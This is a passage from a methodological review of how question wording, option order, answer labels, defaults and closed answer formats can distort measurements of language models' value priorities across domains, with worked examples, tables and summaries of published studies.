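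A single odd wording has little effect on an average over 50 wordings. If it moves a win rate by 40 points, it moves that average by only 0.8 points, but it would move an average over five wordings by eight. An eight-point shift could be mistaken for a domain effect if the wording is read oddly in only one domain.

The choices in this experiment had no stakes and no right answer. Wording may matter less when a scenario gives strong reasons for one side, so the percentages are a poor basis for predicting the results of a study of privacy and safety.

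### What a coefficient of variation leaves out

*Knowing But Not Doing* does concern values. Its ten models completed a standard questionnaire in which people rate how much they resemble short portraits, and also chose between actions in 3,000 situations based on Reddit posts. Each action stood for one of ten values. The researchers ran five wordings of each task and summarised the differences with the coefficient of variation:

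$$CV = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

Here $\mu$ is a value's average score over the five wordings, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its scores, which is roughly how far the score for a typical wording falls from that average. Averaged over the values, this ratio was 9.3% for the questionnaire and 2.5% for the scenario decisions.

If a model rates a value at 4 on the questionnaire's six-point scale, a coefficient of variation of 9.3% means a standard deviation of about 0.37 points. If it picks a value in 10% of its scenario choices, a coefficient of 2.5% means a standard deviation of a quarter of a percentage point. By these figures, wording barely affects the scenario results.

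The two tasks' coefficients are hard to compare directly because the coefficient depends on where a scale starts. If the questionnaire ran from 0 to 5 instead of 1 to 6, the same answers would average 3 and have a coefficient of about 12%. Some of the questionnaire's wordings also changed what the model had to rate, so part of the 9.3% probably comes from framing. The scenario task still looks more stable, but not necessarily by a factor of almost four.

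The coefficient of variation also depends on which value's win rate is used, even when the answers are the same. If privacy beats safety 60% of the time, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points between wordings, privacy's coefficient is 2.5%. Safety then wins 40% of the time with the same standard deviation, so its coefficient is 3.75%. Reporting the standard deviation in percentage points avoids this problem.

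The 2.5% is pooled across domains, so it could also miss wording effects that cancel between them. *Knowing But Not Doing* has 600 scenarios each on work, finance, education, relationships and ethics. The models answered them under all five wordings, so the data could show whether wording affects some domains more than others.

In the study's map of each model's value choices, relationships and ethics formed one cluster and the other three areas formed another. All five areas used the same question wordings, so a simple difference in template cannot explain the clusters. But each area had its own posts and actions, so the models may have been responding to different conflicts.

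### Rewording the scenario

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a personal conflict, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash edit each one. Small edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail such as the weather, or added an irrelevant one. Other edits retold the story in the third person or as a first-person dilemma without the forum's jargon. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then decided who was at fault.

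The small edits changed 7.5% of the verdicts. To measure random variation, van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran each unedited post three times, and the three verdicts were not all the same in 8.3% of cases. They conclude that the small edits had little effect beyond this noise. But 8.3% overstates the noise for this comparison, because three runs have more chances to give different verdicts than the single run that each edited post received. For GPT-4.1, the small edits changed 7.3% of verdicts, while repeated runs gave different verdicts in only 3.9% of cases, so the edits probably had a modest effect beyond noise.

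Changing the point of view had a much larger effect and altered 24.3% of verdicts. The third-person version changed 27.3% and the first-person version 21.3%. Clinical cases usually appear in the third person ("A 54-year-old man tells his doctor..."), while workplace dilemmas often read like requests for advice ("My manager has asked me..."). A researcher who compares domains and keeps each one's usual style would therefore change the point of view along with the domain.

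Edits also changed verdicts more often when the case was close. They changed 8.9% of verdicts that someone other than the narrator was at fault, and 54.0% of verdicts that nobody was. A domain with more evenly balanced dilemmas will therefore seem more sensitive to wording, even if the model processes the text in the same way. Repeating the original prompts separately in each domain gives a fairer baseline.

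Changing what a question emphasises can shift a model's answers as much as a plausible domain effect would. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models on 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, such as the rule against killing. They rewrote the stories to spell out the benefits of breaking the rule, to describe the victims' suffering vividly, or to replace strangers with relatives. They averaged over three forms of question, two option orders and ten repetitions to keep the form of the question from distorting the results. Most shifts towards breaking the rule were between 5 and 15 percentage points.

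In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the scenarios, the same changes shifted answers by 8.3 points for benefits, 10.5 for suffering and 12.2 for relatives. The shift for relatives is hard to call a mistake, since many people think they owe more to their families than to strangers. Replacing a stranger with a relative changes the facts, whereas describing a scream that the original already implied changes only the emphasis. But if medical scenarios describe suffering more vividly than workplace ones, that alone might produce a ten-point gap between the two domains.

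### When a framing effect counts as error

To decide whether two framings should give the same result, researchers can ask whether a consistent person who accepts the same facts both times could favour different options in the two versions. If not, the versions are equivalent, and any difference in the model's answers is measurement error. The researcher should use both versions in every domain and average over them. If a consistent person could favour different options, the versions are different questions, and the researcher should choose the one that the claim is about, use it in every domain, and report the other separately.

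"Should the doctor report the blackouts?" and "Should the doctor keep them secret?" present the same choice if those are the only two options, so the answers should be opposite. Models have nonetheless answered no to both kinds of question. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with 285 Americans on realistic dilemmas. In an example from 404 Media's report on the study, someone is on an important call when their roommate needs help. A model may say no when asked whether to leave the call and help, and no again when asked whether to stay on the call instead of helping. According to PsyPost, the human participants did not show this preference for one answer word. The study tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5, which are all now old.

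If the medical items asked whether the doctor should report the danger and the workplace items asked whether the manager should keep quiet, a model that always answers no would appear to favor privacy in medicine and safety at work.

### Acting and leaving things alone

A preference for answering "no" is easy to confuse with a preference for inaction. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) studied the preference for inaction in *OMIT the Action*, using pairs of dilemmas that have the same two possible outcomes but opposite defaults. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer and badly injured it. In the first version, a friend will put the deer down only if the driver says so. In the second, the friend is about to put it down and will stop only if the driver intervenes. A model that prioritizes ending the deer's suffering should say yes to having the friend act and no to stopping the friend. A model that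 says no both times has chosen inaction twice, which leaves the deer suffering in the first version and lets the friend put it down in the second.

Lee and colleagues built such pairs from an existing set of 680 dilemmas and tested eight models on 218 of them. The share of pairs in which a model answered no to both questions ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55.0% for Gemma 3 12B, a small open model. For GPT-4o mini, it was 45.0%. Gemini answered yes to both questions in 22.7% of pairs, more than any other model, so its low share of double noes does not mean that the framing had no effect on it.

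These rates are high partly because of how the researchers selected the dilemmas. They had a model play five kinds of moral philosopher and kept the dilemmas on which the five disagreed about the outcome. The average rate of double noes was about 30% in this selection and about 17% in a random sample from all 657 usable pairs. The higher figure is for hard cases and probably overstates the rate for typical scenarios.

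In both versions of each dilemma, "no" means inaction, so the design can't distinguish a model that avoids acting from one that tends to answer "no" however the question is worded. Two more questions would separate them. The table applies this to the case of the driver's doctor and shows how three imaginary models would answer.

| What happens by default | Question: should the doctor... | Always says no | Always prefers inaction | Always prefers privacy |
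|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report goes out | send a report? | No (privacy) | No (privacy) | No |
| No report goes out | leave the report unsent? | No (safety) | Yes (privacy) | Yes |
| The clinic will send a report tomorrow | cancel the report? | No (safety) | No (safety) | Yes |
| The clinic will send a report tomorrow | let the report go out? | No (privacy) | Yes (safety) | No |

The model that always says no and the model that always prefers inaction each favour privacy on two of the four questions. Only their individual answers show that neither is weighing the values. A researcher who asked only the question in the first row would conclude that all three models always favour privacy.

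Under the rule above, a preference for "no" is an error, but a preference for inaction is not necessarily one. Some people believe that causing a harm is worse than allowing it, and they could consistently refuse both to send a report and to cancel one. Lee and colleagues say that their measure does not imply that either action or inaction is morally better. A study of value priorities should use both defaults in every domain and separately report cases where the model chooses inaction under both, since that pattern favours neither privacy nor safety.

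The type of default should also match across domains. Lee and colleagues let the model that rewrote their dilemmas choose the most natural setup, such as a payment already scheduled, a friend about to act, or an institution's automatic process. Medical scenarios suit institutional processes, so a domain comparison that allowed the same freedom might compare institutions with friends. They also banned setups in which the decision-maker would have to overrule a superior, because the superior's authority might lead a model to answer no. This problem would easily arise in workplace scenarios.

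Prompts that asked for reasoning had mixed effects on the bias. On average, models gave fewer double noes when they reasoned step by step or stated a moral principle before answering, but more when they had to give a tentative answer and then argue against it. The prompts that reduced double noes also raised the rate of double yeses. A researcher who asks for reasoning should therefore do so in every domain, and should not assume that it removes the effect of framing.

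### Changing who answers and by what standard

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) compares three questions about someone who witnesses a crime: "Is it right to report it in that situation?", "Do people report it in that situation?" and "Do you report it in that situation?" The scenarios cross four levels of severity with four degrees of closeness between the witness and the criminal, from stranger to family member. With several versions of each, there were 1,296 prompts, which the researchers ran three times on six models.

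All six models almost always answered that reporting was right, with median rates above 90%. They predicted that people would report much less often, and these predictions varied far more with closeness to the offender and severity of the offense. For example, o3-mini answered that it was right to report a best friend's burglary, but predicted that people would not report it. The models' answers about themselves resembled their answers about what is right.

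These answers don't contradict each other, since people often fail to do what they think is right. By the rule, "right" and "do people" are different questions, and the choice between them affects how large a domain effect can look. If nearly every answer to "Is it right?" is yes, medicine and the workplace can differ only a little on that question, but they can differ much more on predictions about what people do. "Right" can also mean either permitted or required, so someone who thinks the doctor may do either could say yes both to reporting and to keeping the secret. Asking "Should the doctor report or keep the secret?" avoids this ambiguity.

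Asking the model for advice also differs from asking it to act. An adviser may defer to the wishes of the person who has to live with the decision, while an agent makes the decision itself. Measuring the effect of the role requires giving the model the same scenarios in both roles, as in *ContextAdapt*, where changing the role made little difference. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, also include both roles, but their 156 adviser dilemmas come from film plots and their 151 agent dilemmas from a collection about risky situations for AI systems. When they added two further options to each dilemma, GPT-5's choices in favour of freedom fell by 7.1 percentage points in the adviser dilemmas and rose by 0.8 in the agent ones. This difference may come from the role or from the change in subject matter from films to AI systems.

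The effect of a small change of perspective needs to be compared with the effect of changes that don't alter the question's meaning. Oh and Demberg changed "which case is better for autonomous driving" to "which case is better for you". This altered 13.9% of Llama 3.1 70B's answers, but adding a pair of bars between parts of the prompt altered 10.9%. The effect also varied by type of dilemma. In cases that set humans against pets, where this model was otherwise fairly stable, the new phrase changed about 31% of answers, while three trivial formatting changes altered between 4% and 7%. These figures also count changes that appeared only when the options had different labels. Even so, the phrase seems to have affected some preferences far more than others, and it may well have changed the question's meaning, since what is better for "you" need not be better for the people in the road.

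Telling the model which standard to apply can change the question even more. To build their test, Lee and colleagues told GPT-4.1 mini to reason strictly by one of five standards, such as the greatest total well-being, rules that everyone could follow, or the needs of people in a caring relationship. In 218 of the 657 pairs of dilemmas, about a third, at least two standards led the model to favour opposite outcomes, and each preference held under both defaults. These differences are not errors, because a consistent person could also reach opposite conclusions by applying different standards.

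Ordinary professional phrases can steer a model toward a different moral standard in each domain, much as an instruction to reason as a utilitarian only in medicine would. "What is in the patient's best interest?" makes one person's welfare the standard, while "What should a responsible manager do?" suggests a duty to the whole workforce. If the model's answers have the driver's doctor keep his secret but his manager report him, the difference may come from the wording. A neutral question such as "What should the doctor do?" leaves the model to determine whether medical standards matter and which ones to apply.

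## Balancing option order and answer labels

A forced-choice question lists one option before the other and usually labels each with a letter or number. Both the order and the labels affect which option models pick. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that three base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants, picked the first option on at least 94.9% of opinion questions. Assistants usually have a weaker position bias, but it can differ between domains, as Blumer and colleagues found with names and cities.

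The usual remedy is counterbalancing, which means presenting each choice in both option orders and combining the results. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) did this for every pair of situations when it asked models which was morally worse, and any study of value priorities should do the same. But the combined figure can hide the fact that a model ignores the options altogether. It can also differ between domains even when the model's preferences are the same in both.

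### Separating position from letter

Suppose a model answers A when option A is "Keep the driver's secret", and answers A again after the two options trade places. This is a position lock, but the model could be choosing either the letter A or whichever option is listed first, since A came first both times. A researcher can find out which by varying the letters and the order of the options separately. The table shows how three imaginary models would answer.

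| Printed first | Printed second | Always picks letter A | Always picks the first option | Always prefers privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Keep the secret | B: Report | A (privacy) | A (privacy) | A |
| A: Report | B: Keep the secret | A (safety) | A (safety) | B |
| B: Keep the secret | A: Report | A (safety) | B (privacy) | B |
| B: Report | A: Keep the secret | A (privacy) | B (safety) | A |

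Ordinary counterbalancing uses only the top two rows. These stop either habit from favouring one value, but you need all four rows to tell the habits apart. This matters when choosing a fix, because removing the letters and asking the model to write out its choice may help a model that follows letters, but not one that picks whichever option comes first.

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews the dispute over whether models more often favor certain answer letters or certain positions. In one 2024 study, removing the letters cut a measure of the bias from 5.5 to 1.0 for GPT-3.5 and from 28.7 to 13.7 for Falcon-7B, which suggests that letters mattered more than position for these old models. Other researchers have found a preference for later options. *GYROval* concludes that the size of the bias is well established but its direction is not. Neither telling a model that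 the order is random nor asking it to reason step by step eliminates the bias.

Position bias also varies among newer models. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models on 20 moral dilemmas, using 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting and 1.35 million calls. When the answers were "yes" and "no", the Gemini models favoured the answer printed first, while the larger position effects among Claude models favoured the last. Changing the labels could reverse the direction, as it did between yes/no and A/B answers for one Gemini model whose only clear bias was for position. A team that used "yes" and "no" for medical questions and letters for workplace questions could therefore introduce opposite position effects in the two domains.

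Balancing the positions and letters of the options does not remove a bias toward answering in the affirmative. With lettered options, GPT-5.6 Luna with reasoning off tended to choose the affirmative answer, whichever letter stood for it and whether the question asked about approving or opposing. This bias measured 0.42 on a scale where 1 is the strongest possible, although the model seemed almost free of bias when Huang compared its yes/no answers to opposite questions. Asking the opposite question is therefore still necessary when labels are balanced.

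### Both orders for every scenario

Some studies balance option order across the whole set of scenarios but not within each one. *CCD-Bench* (2025) gave 17 models 2,182 dilemmas with ten options each, one per cultural region. It rotated the options so that every region appeared about equally often in every position. The models gave 36,977 valid answers, about one per model per dilemma, so each model saw each dilemma in only one arrangement.

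*CCD-Bench* reports negligible position bias, but when a model chose the option for Confucian Asia, that option was in first place 15.6% of the time, compared with the 10% expected by chance. This figure pools all 17 models, so a preference for early options in some could cancel a preference for late options in others. Each dilemma also has only one option order, so nobody can check whether a different order would have changed a particular answer.

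Suppose a researcher writes 20 medical scenarios that ask a model to choose between privacy and safety, and lists privacy first in ten of them. If those ten happen to involve milder dangers, the effect of order is confounded with the effect of severity. Running every scenario in both orders removes this problem because the facts are then the same for each order.

Choosing the order at random is riskier still in a small study. With ten scenarios per domain, tossing a coin for each scenario will put the same option first in seven or more of them about a third of the time. A model that always picks the first option would then seem to choose privacy in at least 70% of the scenarios or at most 30%. The split could easily lean in opposite directions in medicine and the workplace.

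### How a position lock looks like neutrality

A model that always picks the option in the same position gets a 50% win rate when both orders are combined, the same as a model that has no preference and answers at random. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) studied how often researchers might confuse the two.

They wrote 18 dilemmas in Korean, each setting two values against each other, such as confidentiality and care. Eight were workplace dilemmas, and the other ten covered a broader range of values. Nine models answered each dilemma 40 times, 20 times in each order, with a single letter. Won and colleagues then calculated an extremity index, which measures how far a model's choices are from an even split:

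$$\text{extremity} = \frac{1}{18}\sum_{i=1}^{18} 2\,\lvert P_i - 0.5 \rvert$$

Here $P_i$ is the share of the 40 answers to dilemma $i$ that favour a given value of the pair. The index is 1 if the model always picks the same value within each dilemma, and 0 if it splits its answers evenly in every dilemma. A researcher might take a low index to mean that the model has no firm values.

A dilemma also counted as locked if the model's most common letter was the same in both orders. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 20 draws in each order, so its $P_i$ was exactly 0.5. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the options swapped places, choosing the same value in 93% of draws.

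| Model | Extremity | Locked dilemmas (of 18) | One minus the lock fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.06 | 18 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34 | 11 | 0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 | 9 | 0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.77 | 1 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.78 | 4 | 0.78 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.79 | 3 | 0.83 |
| Grok-3 | 0.79 | 2 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | 1 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.95 | 0 | 1.00 |

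The three models that look least committed also have the most locks. Opus's extremity was 0.62 on the seven dilemmas it did not lock, and Sonnet's was 0.87 on the nine it did not lock. These figures probably overstate the models' overall commitment, because a model is more likely to follow the content where it has a strong preference.

Some locks are accidents. A model with no preference that answers at random also has a most common letter in each order, and the two letters sometimes match. With 20 draws, the chance of an exact tie is 0.176, which leaves 0.412 for a majority of A and 0.412 for a majority of B. The chance of the same majority in both orders is therefore

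$$2 \times 0.412^2 = 0.339$$

About 6 of the 18 dilemmas would count as locked even if the model favored neither letter. Chance could easily explain Sonnet's 9 locked dilemmas, but not DeepSeek's 18 or Opus's 11.

Won and colleagues suggest that more draws or an exact test for each dilemma would make the measure more precise. More draws alone, however, would raise the chance floor towards one half, because ties would become rarer. A study that runs each order only once has a floor of exactly one half. A stricter rule is better. If a lock requires the same letter in at least 15 of 20 draws in both orders, a model answering at random has less than a one in a thousand chance of locking any given dilemma.

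### Why the correlation is so strong

The correlation between extremity and the lock fraction across the nine models is −0.986. Won and colleagues explain that this follows largely from how they defined the two measures.

A fully locked dilemma has a $P_i$ of 0.5 and adds nothing to extremity, while an unlocked dilemma can add at most 1/18. Extremity therefore cannot be much higher than one minus the lock fraction (last column of the table). Every model except DeepSeek reached between 82% and 100% of this limit. If all nine models had split evenly on locked dilemmas and been completely decisive on the others, the correlation would have been exactly −1, whatever they valued. The observed correlation is still −0.991 without the four Anthropic models, as expected of a relationship that comes mostly from the definitions.

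The limit is approximate because a lock depends only on the majority letter. Suppose a model answers B in 20 of 20 draws in one order and in 15 of 20 in the other. The dilemma counts as locked, but the model has chosen one value 25 times and the other 15 times, so the dilemma adds a little to extremity. DeepSeek could therefore score 0.06 with every dilemma locked.

The data still show that the low scores did not come from models answering every dilemma at random. A model that did so would have a lock fraction of about 0.34 and an extremity of about 0.13, far below the limit of 0.66. None of the nine models came close to this combination.

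### The same model through different software

Won and colleagues first accessed each model through software typical of its provider. They used a subscription command-line client for the Claude models and, for DeepSeek, an agent program that limited how much the model could reason. They then retested the three lowest-scoring models through the providers' direct interfaces, with and without reasoning.

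| Model | Original software | Direct access, no reasoning | Direct access, reasoning allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34 (61% locked) | 0.66 (39%) | 0.64 (22%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 (50% locked) | 0.79 (28%) | 0.67 (17%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.06 (100% locked) | not available | 0.63 (22%) |

For the Claude models, the whole rise in extremity came with the change of software, before Won and colleagues allowed any reasoning. Allowing reasoning reduced the locks further, though Opus reasoned on only 17.6% of prompts even at the highest setting. Won and colleagues do not treat the results with reasoning as the models' true values, but those results do show that DeepSeek's original score was a poor guide to how it chooses under other conditions.

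The software used to access the models also changed which values they chose. Moving Opus from the subscription client to direct access shifted its choice rates by an average of 31 percentage points and reversed its preference on 4 of the 18 dilemmas. GPT-5.5's rates differed by less than one point between two routes, but shifted by about 25 points through a third. The instructions that software adds to a prompt may be part of the cause. When Won and colleagues added typical instructions of this kind to direct access, Opus's rates shifted by 17 points and Sonnet's by 13. These shifts are another reason to test every domain through the same software.

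Locks are less common in some later results. When Claude Opus 5 answered the dilemmas in English, it locked at most one of the 18 at any level of reasoning effort. In Korean, with a different reasoning setting, it locked three. Researchers therefore need to measure locks under their own study's conditions.

A faulty scoring program can also create locks. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to choose in 26 of 40 answers to one dilemma, with replies such as "I cannot reduce this choice to A or B". The original program searched these replies for any A or B and recorded one as the model's choice, which made the dilemma look locked. The corrected program accepted only replies that began with A or B. Won and colleagues found the mistake because they had kept the full text of every answer.

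Won and colleagues also gave Opus and Haiku eight questions of taste, such as picking a name for a café. Opus's extremity was 0.03 on these questions, compared with 0.34 on the value dilemmas, and Haiku's was 0.53, compared with 0.77. The models seem to choose less firmly on taste than on values, but the researchers did not report lock fractions for the taste questions, and they acknowledge that Opus may have had no preference or may have repeated a letter.

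### Can a lock mean indifference?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, read the same behaviour differently, as a sign of indifference. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which outcome each model preferred. They swapped the order of each pair, usually asked each version ten times, and averaged the results, so a model that always answered A chose each outcome 50% of the time. They then fitted a score to each outcome so that the gap between two scores predicted how often the model would prefer one outcome to the other.

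The researchers have good reasons for this reading. Locks became rarer in larger models, and in the leading models of the time they occurred on pairs where the model had no firm preference. On these pairs, GPT-4o tended to answer A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B. A model that must choose but has no preference could reasonably settle on one letter. Averaging over both orders also made the fitted scores much better at predicting choices that the researchers had held back.

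In the clearest example, GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, and it answered A in both orders. With $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and with $1,000 it chose the car in both. The content of the options evidently affected its answers, and it repeated a letter only when the two options were close in value.

However, a constant bias towards the letter A would produce the same answers, because the bias would determine the answer in close cases and the content would determine it in the rest. GPT-4o might slightly prefer the car to $3,000, but not by enough to overcome its bias towards A. The answers show only that the sum it considers equal to a car is somewhere between $1,000 and $10,000. The better predictions don't show which explanation is right, because averaging would also remove a letter bias unrelated to indifference.

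A lock therefore suggests that the model's preference is weak compared with its bias toward one letter. If only a few scenarios in a domain are locked, treating those preferences as nearly even does little harm. That assumption is much riskier for a model like DeepSeek, which locked all 18 dilemmas but made clear choices on most of them under other conditions. A researcher can test a lock by varying the stakes, as Mazeika and colleagues varied the money. In the van driver scenario, the researcher could make another blackout more likely in one version and less likely in another. If the model keeps answering B however likely the blackout is, the scenario provides almost no evidence about its priorities.

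### When equal preferences look different

Position bias can create a false domain effect even when the counterbalancing is perfect. This is easiest to see in log-odds. If a model chooses privacy with probability $p$, the log-odds are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has 1, and 98% has 4. The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ converts log-odds back into a rate.

Let $t$ be the strength of the model's preference for privacy and $b$ its pull towards the first printed option. Then

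$$P(\text{privacy, printed first}) = \sigma(t+b)$$

$$P(\text{privacy, printed second}) = \sigma(t-b)$$

Suppose $t$ is 1 in both medicine and the workplace, so the model's preferences are the same. In medicine the model has no position bias, so $b$ is 0, but in the workplace $b$ is 3.

| | Medicine ($b = 0$) | Workplace ($b = 3$) |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy printed first | 73% | 98% |
| Privacy printed second | 73% | 12% |
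| Average of the two rates | 73% | 55% |
| Average of the two log-odds | 1 | 1 |

Privacy appears 18 points weaker in the workplace than in medicine when the rates are averaged, because rates cannot go above 100%. When privacy is first, the pull can raise its rate by only 25 points, but when privacy is second, the same pull lowers its rate by 61 points. Averaging the log-odds instead gives $(4 + (-2))/2 = 1$ for the workplace, the same as for medicine. The researcher has to convert each rate to log-odds before averaging, because the log-odds of the averaged 55% are only 0.2.

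Testing a second value pair would not expose the mistake. Suppose the model has no preference between honesty and kindness in either domain. That pair stays at 50% however strong the pull is, while privacy falls from 73% to 55%. The results then show an interaction between value pair and domain, as they would if the domain effect were real.

A strong enough pull can also reverse a real difference between domains. If the workplace preference were 2 and the pull were 4, privacy would average 56% in the workplace, well below the 73% in medicine, even though the preference is stronger in the workplace. However, the average in this model is above 50% whenever $t$ is positive, so counterbalancing still shows which value the language model prefers, even when it misrepresents how strongly.

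Huang fitted a model of the same form to his data and pointed out that strong preferences hide the pull. If the preference $t$ is 6 and the pull $b$ is 2, the rates in the two orders are 99.97% and 98%, so order seems not to matter. If $t$ is 0, the same pull gives 88% and 12%. A larger gap between orders in one domain may therefore mean only that the language model's preferences there are weaker.

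Log-odds don't help in a domain where the model always gives the same letter. If $t$ is 1 and $b$ is 5, the model will give the same letter in all 40 draws about two times in three, and it would usually do so if $t$ were 0 as well. Those 40 answers are therefore almost no help in telling a moderate preference for privacy from none.

### Order effects that depend on the subject

The false effect in the example occurs only if the pull differs between domains. No study here measures exactly that difference for privacy and safety, but two found order effects that depend heavily on content.

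In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge a person who makes a statistical guess about gender. In one scenario, a man and a woman have each put out a fire, and the person says that the man is more likely to be a firefighter. Other scenarios involved butchers and construction workers. The models rated the person's fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence on seven-point scales. The researchers varied whether the man or the woman came first in the comparison.

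The effect of this order depended on the profession. Of the variation left after removing the average effects of order and profession, the interaction between the two accounted for 28.5% in Claude's ratings and 37.7% in GPT-4o's. It accounted for 0.2% among 604 people who answered the same questions in an earlier study. The order that varied was that of the people in the description, not the answer options, and the models gave ratings rather than forced choices. Still, professions are similar to the domains a study might compare. If such a study always mentioned the man first, the differences it found between professions would depend partly on that decision.

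In a separate experiment about a doctor, Vitali and Banaji found no order effect in either model. This result means little for Claude, which gave the lowest possible rating on all four scales in 99.5% of its answers, so an order effect could hardly have shown up.

Liu and colleagues trained three small open models on survey answers, varying how many matched the majority view of each of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. Models trained on more of a group's answers agreed with that group more. The researchers then reversed the order of the answer options but left the numbers in place, so that number 1 stood before what had been the last answer. In most cases the trend reversed too, and models trained on more of a group's answers agreed with it less.

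The models had apparently learned to prefer certain numbers. Many of the questions listed answers in order of strength, such as "very harmful" to "very helpful", so certain numbers often matched one side of a debate. In the religion questions used for training, one group's majority answer had the higher number 67% of the time, so a preference for high numbers would have looked like agreement with that group. Such a preference could also look like a difference between domains if the private option usually had the higher number in medicine and the lower one at work. Replacing the numbers with letters also weakened the measured preferences, possibly because the models had trained only on numbered answers.

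These models had unusual training, but ordinary versions of the same three also depended on option order. With the options reversed, their answers differed from those under the other four prompts on an average of 47% to 51% of questions. Each of the other prompts, which changed the wording or the labels, had a lower average rate of disagreement for every model. All of these models are small, and larger ones may be more consistent. Mazeika and colleagues compared several sets of labels, including A and B, 1 and 2, and Red and Blue. With results averaged over both orders, GPT-4o ranked outcomes in much the same way under each set.

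### Reporting the results

A study should first report the win rate in each order separately for each domain. In the worked example, privacy wins 98% of the time when it comes first and 12% when it comes second, so a reader who saw only the 55% average would miss the effect of order. The study should also report separate counts of refusals and unclear answers for each order, because a model may refuse more often in one domain.

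Studies should report the lock fraction for each domain alongside these rates, with the rule for calling a scenario locked and the fraction expected by chance. A study-wide figure is not enough because it can hide differences between domains. If 20% of all scenarios are locked, the locked ones could be spread evenly across domains, or they could make up 40% of one of two equally large domains and none of the other.

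The study should then estimate the preference on the log-odds scale. Suppose the model chooses privacy $k_1$ times out of $n$ when privacy comes first and $k_2$ times out of $n$ when it comes second. For each scenario, a simple estimate is

$$\hat{t} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\log\frac{k_1 + 0.5}{n - k_1 + 0.5} + \log\frac{k_2 + 0.5}{n - k_2 + 0.5}\right]$$

Subtracting the second logarithm from the first and halving the result gives an estimate of the pull, which researchers can compare between domains. Adding 0.5 to each count keeps the estimate finite when a model gives the same answer in every draw, but the estimate then depends heavily on the 0.5. With open models, researchers can avoid this dependence by reading the probability of each letter directly, as Liu and colleagues did to record their models' answers.

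If one domain has many more locks than another, the study should report which value the model prefers in each but make no claim about the size of the difference. It can then try other labels or allow reasoning, making the same change in every domain, and check whether the locks disappear. Dropping the locked scenarios would make the model's priorities look stronger than they are, because locks are most likely where preferences are weak. This bias would be largest in the domain that lost the most scenarios.

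## Choosing among closed answer formats

A forced choice between keeping a driver's blackouts secret and reporting them gets an answer even from a model that has no preference. Researchers can instead add options such as "equal" and "depends", or ask the model to rate each option separately. All three formats are closed, because the researcher writes the possible answers in advance, but they measure different things.

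| | Forced choice | Choice with abstention | Ratings of each option alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | "Should the doctor keep the secret or report?" | The same question, with "equal" and "depends" as extra options | "How acceptable is it to keep the secret, from 1 to 5?", then the same for reporting |
| What it measures | Which value the model favours when it has to pick | How often the model commits itself, and to which value | How far the model endorses each option |
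| What it hides | Whether the model has any preference | What the model would do in the cases it leaves open | Which option the model would choose if it rates both at 4 |
| Usual way to a ranking | Win rates | Win rates after discarding the abstentions | Average ratings |

Researchers disagree about how forced choice distorts results, and *GYROval* reviews the dispute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models' survey answers move towards random after adjusting for option order and labels, which suggests that the format produced much of the apparent opinion. Kabir and colleagues found that cultural patterns grew stronger when models could answer freely, so the closed options may have hidden them. Moore and colleagues found fairly similar answers either way. These results are compatible because a forced choice can create a preference where the model has none and obscure one that neither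 option expresses well. No standard correction therefore exists, and a study has to measure the effect of its own format.

### What "Mind the Gap" found about abstention

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested how much the option to abstain changes a ranking. They ranked the same 16 values, such as privacy, truthfulness and justice, in two ways for each of 24 models. The stated ranking came from abstract questions about which of two values should take priority when they conflict. The revealed ranking came from 3,000 dilemmas in which an AI system must choose between two actions. Choosing an action counted as a win for the values behind it and a loss for the values behind the other. They turned these results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

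They then calculated Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if the orders match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. In each part of the test, the model either had to pick a side or could also answer "equal" or "depends". Neutral answers did not count towards either ranking.

| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
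| Forced choice | Forced choice | Very different from model to model; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Abstention allowed | Forced choice | Markedly higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Abstention allowed | Abstention allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

Models often abstained. On the abstract questions, the share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2% to 100%. On the dilemmas, the Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models mostly still chose a side, while versions of Mistral 3 8B abstained almost every time and Gemma 3 4B answered "equal" in about 70% of cases.

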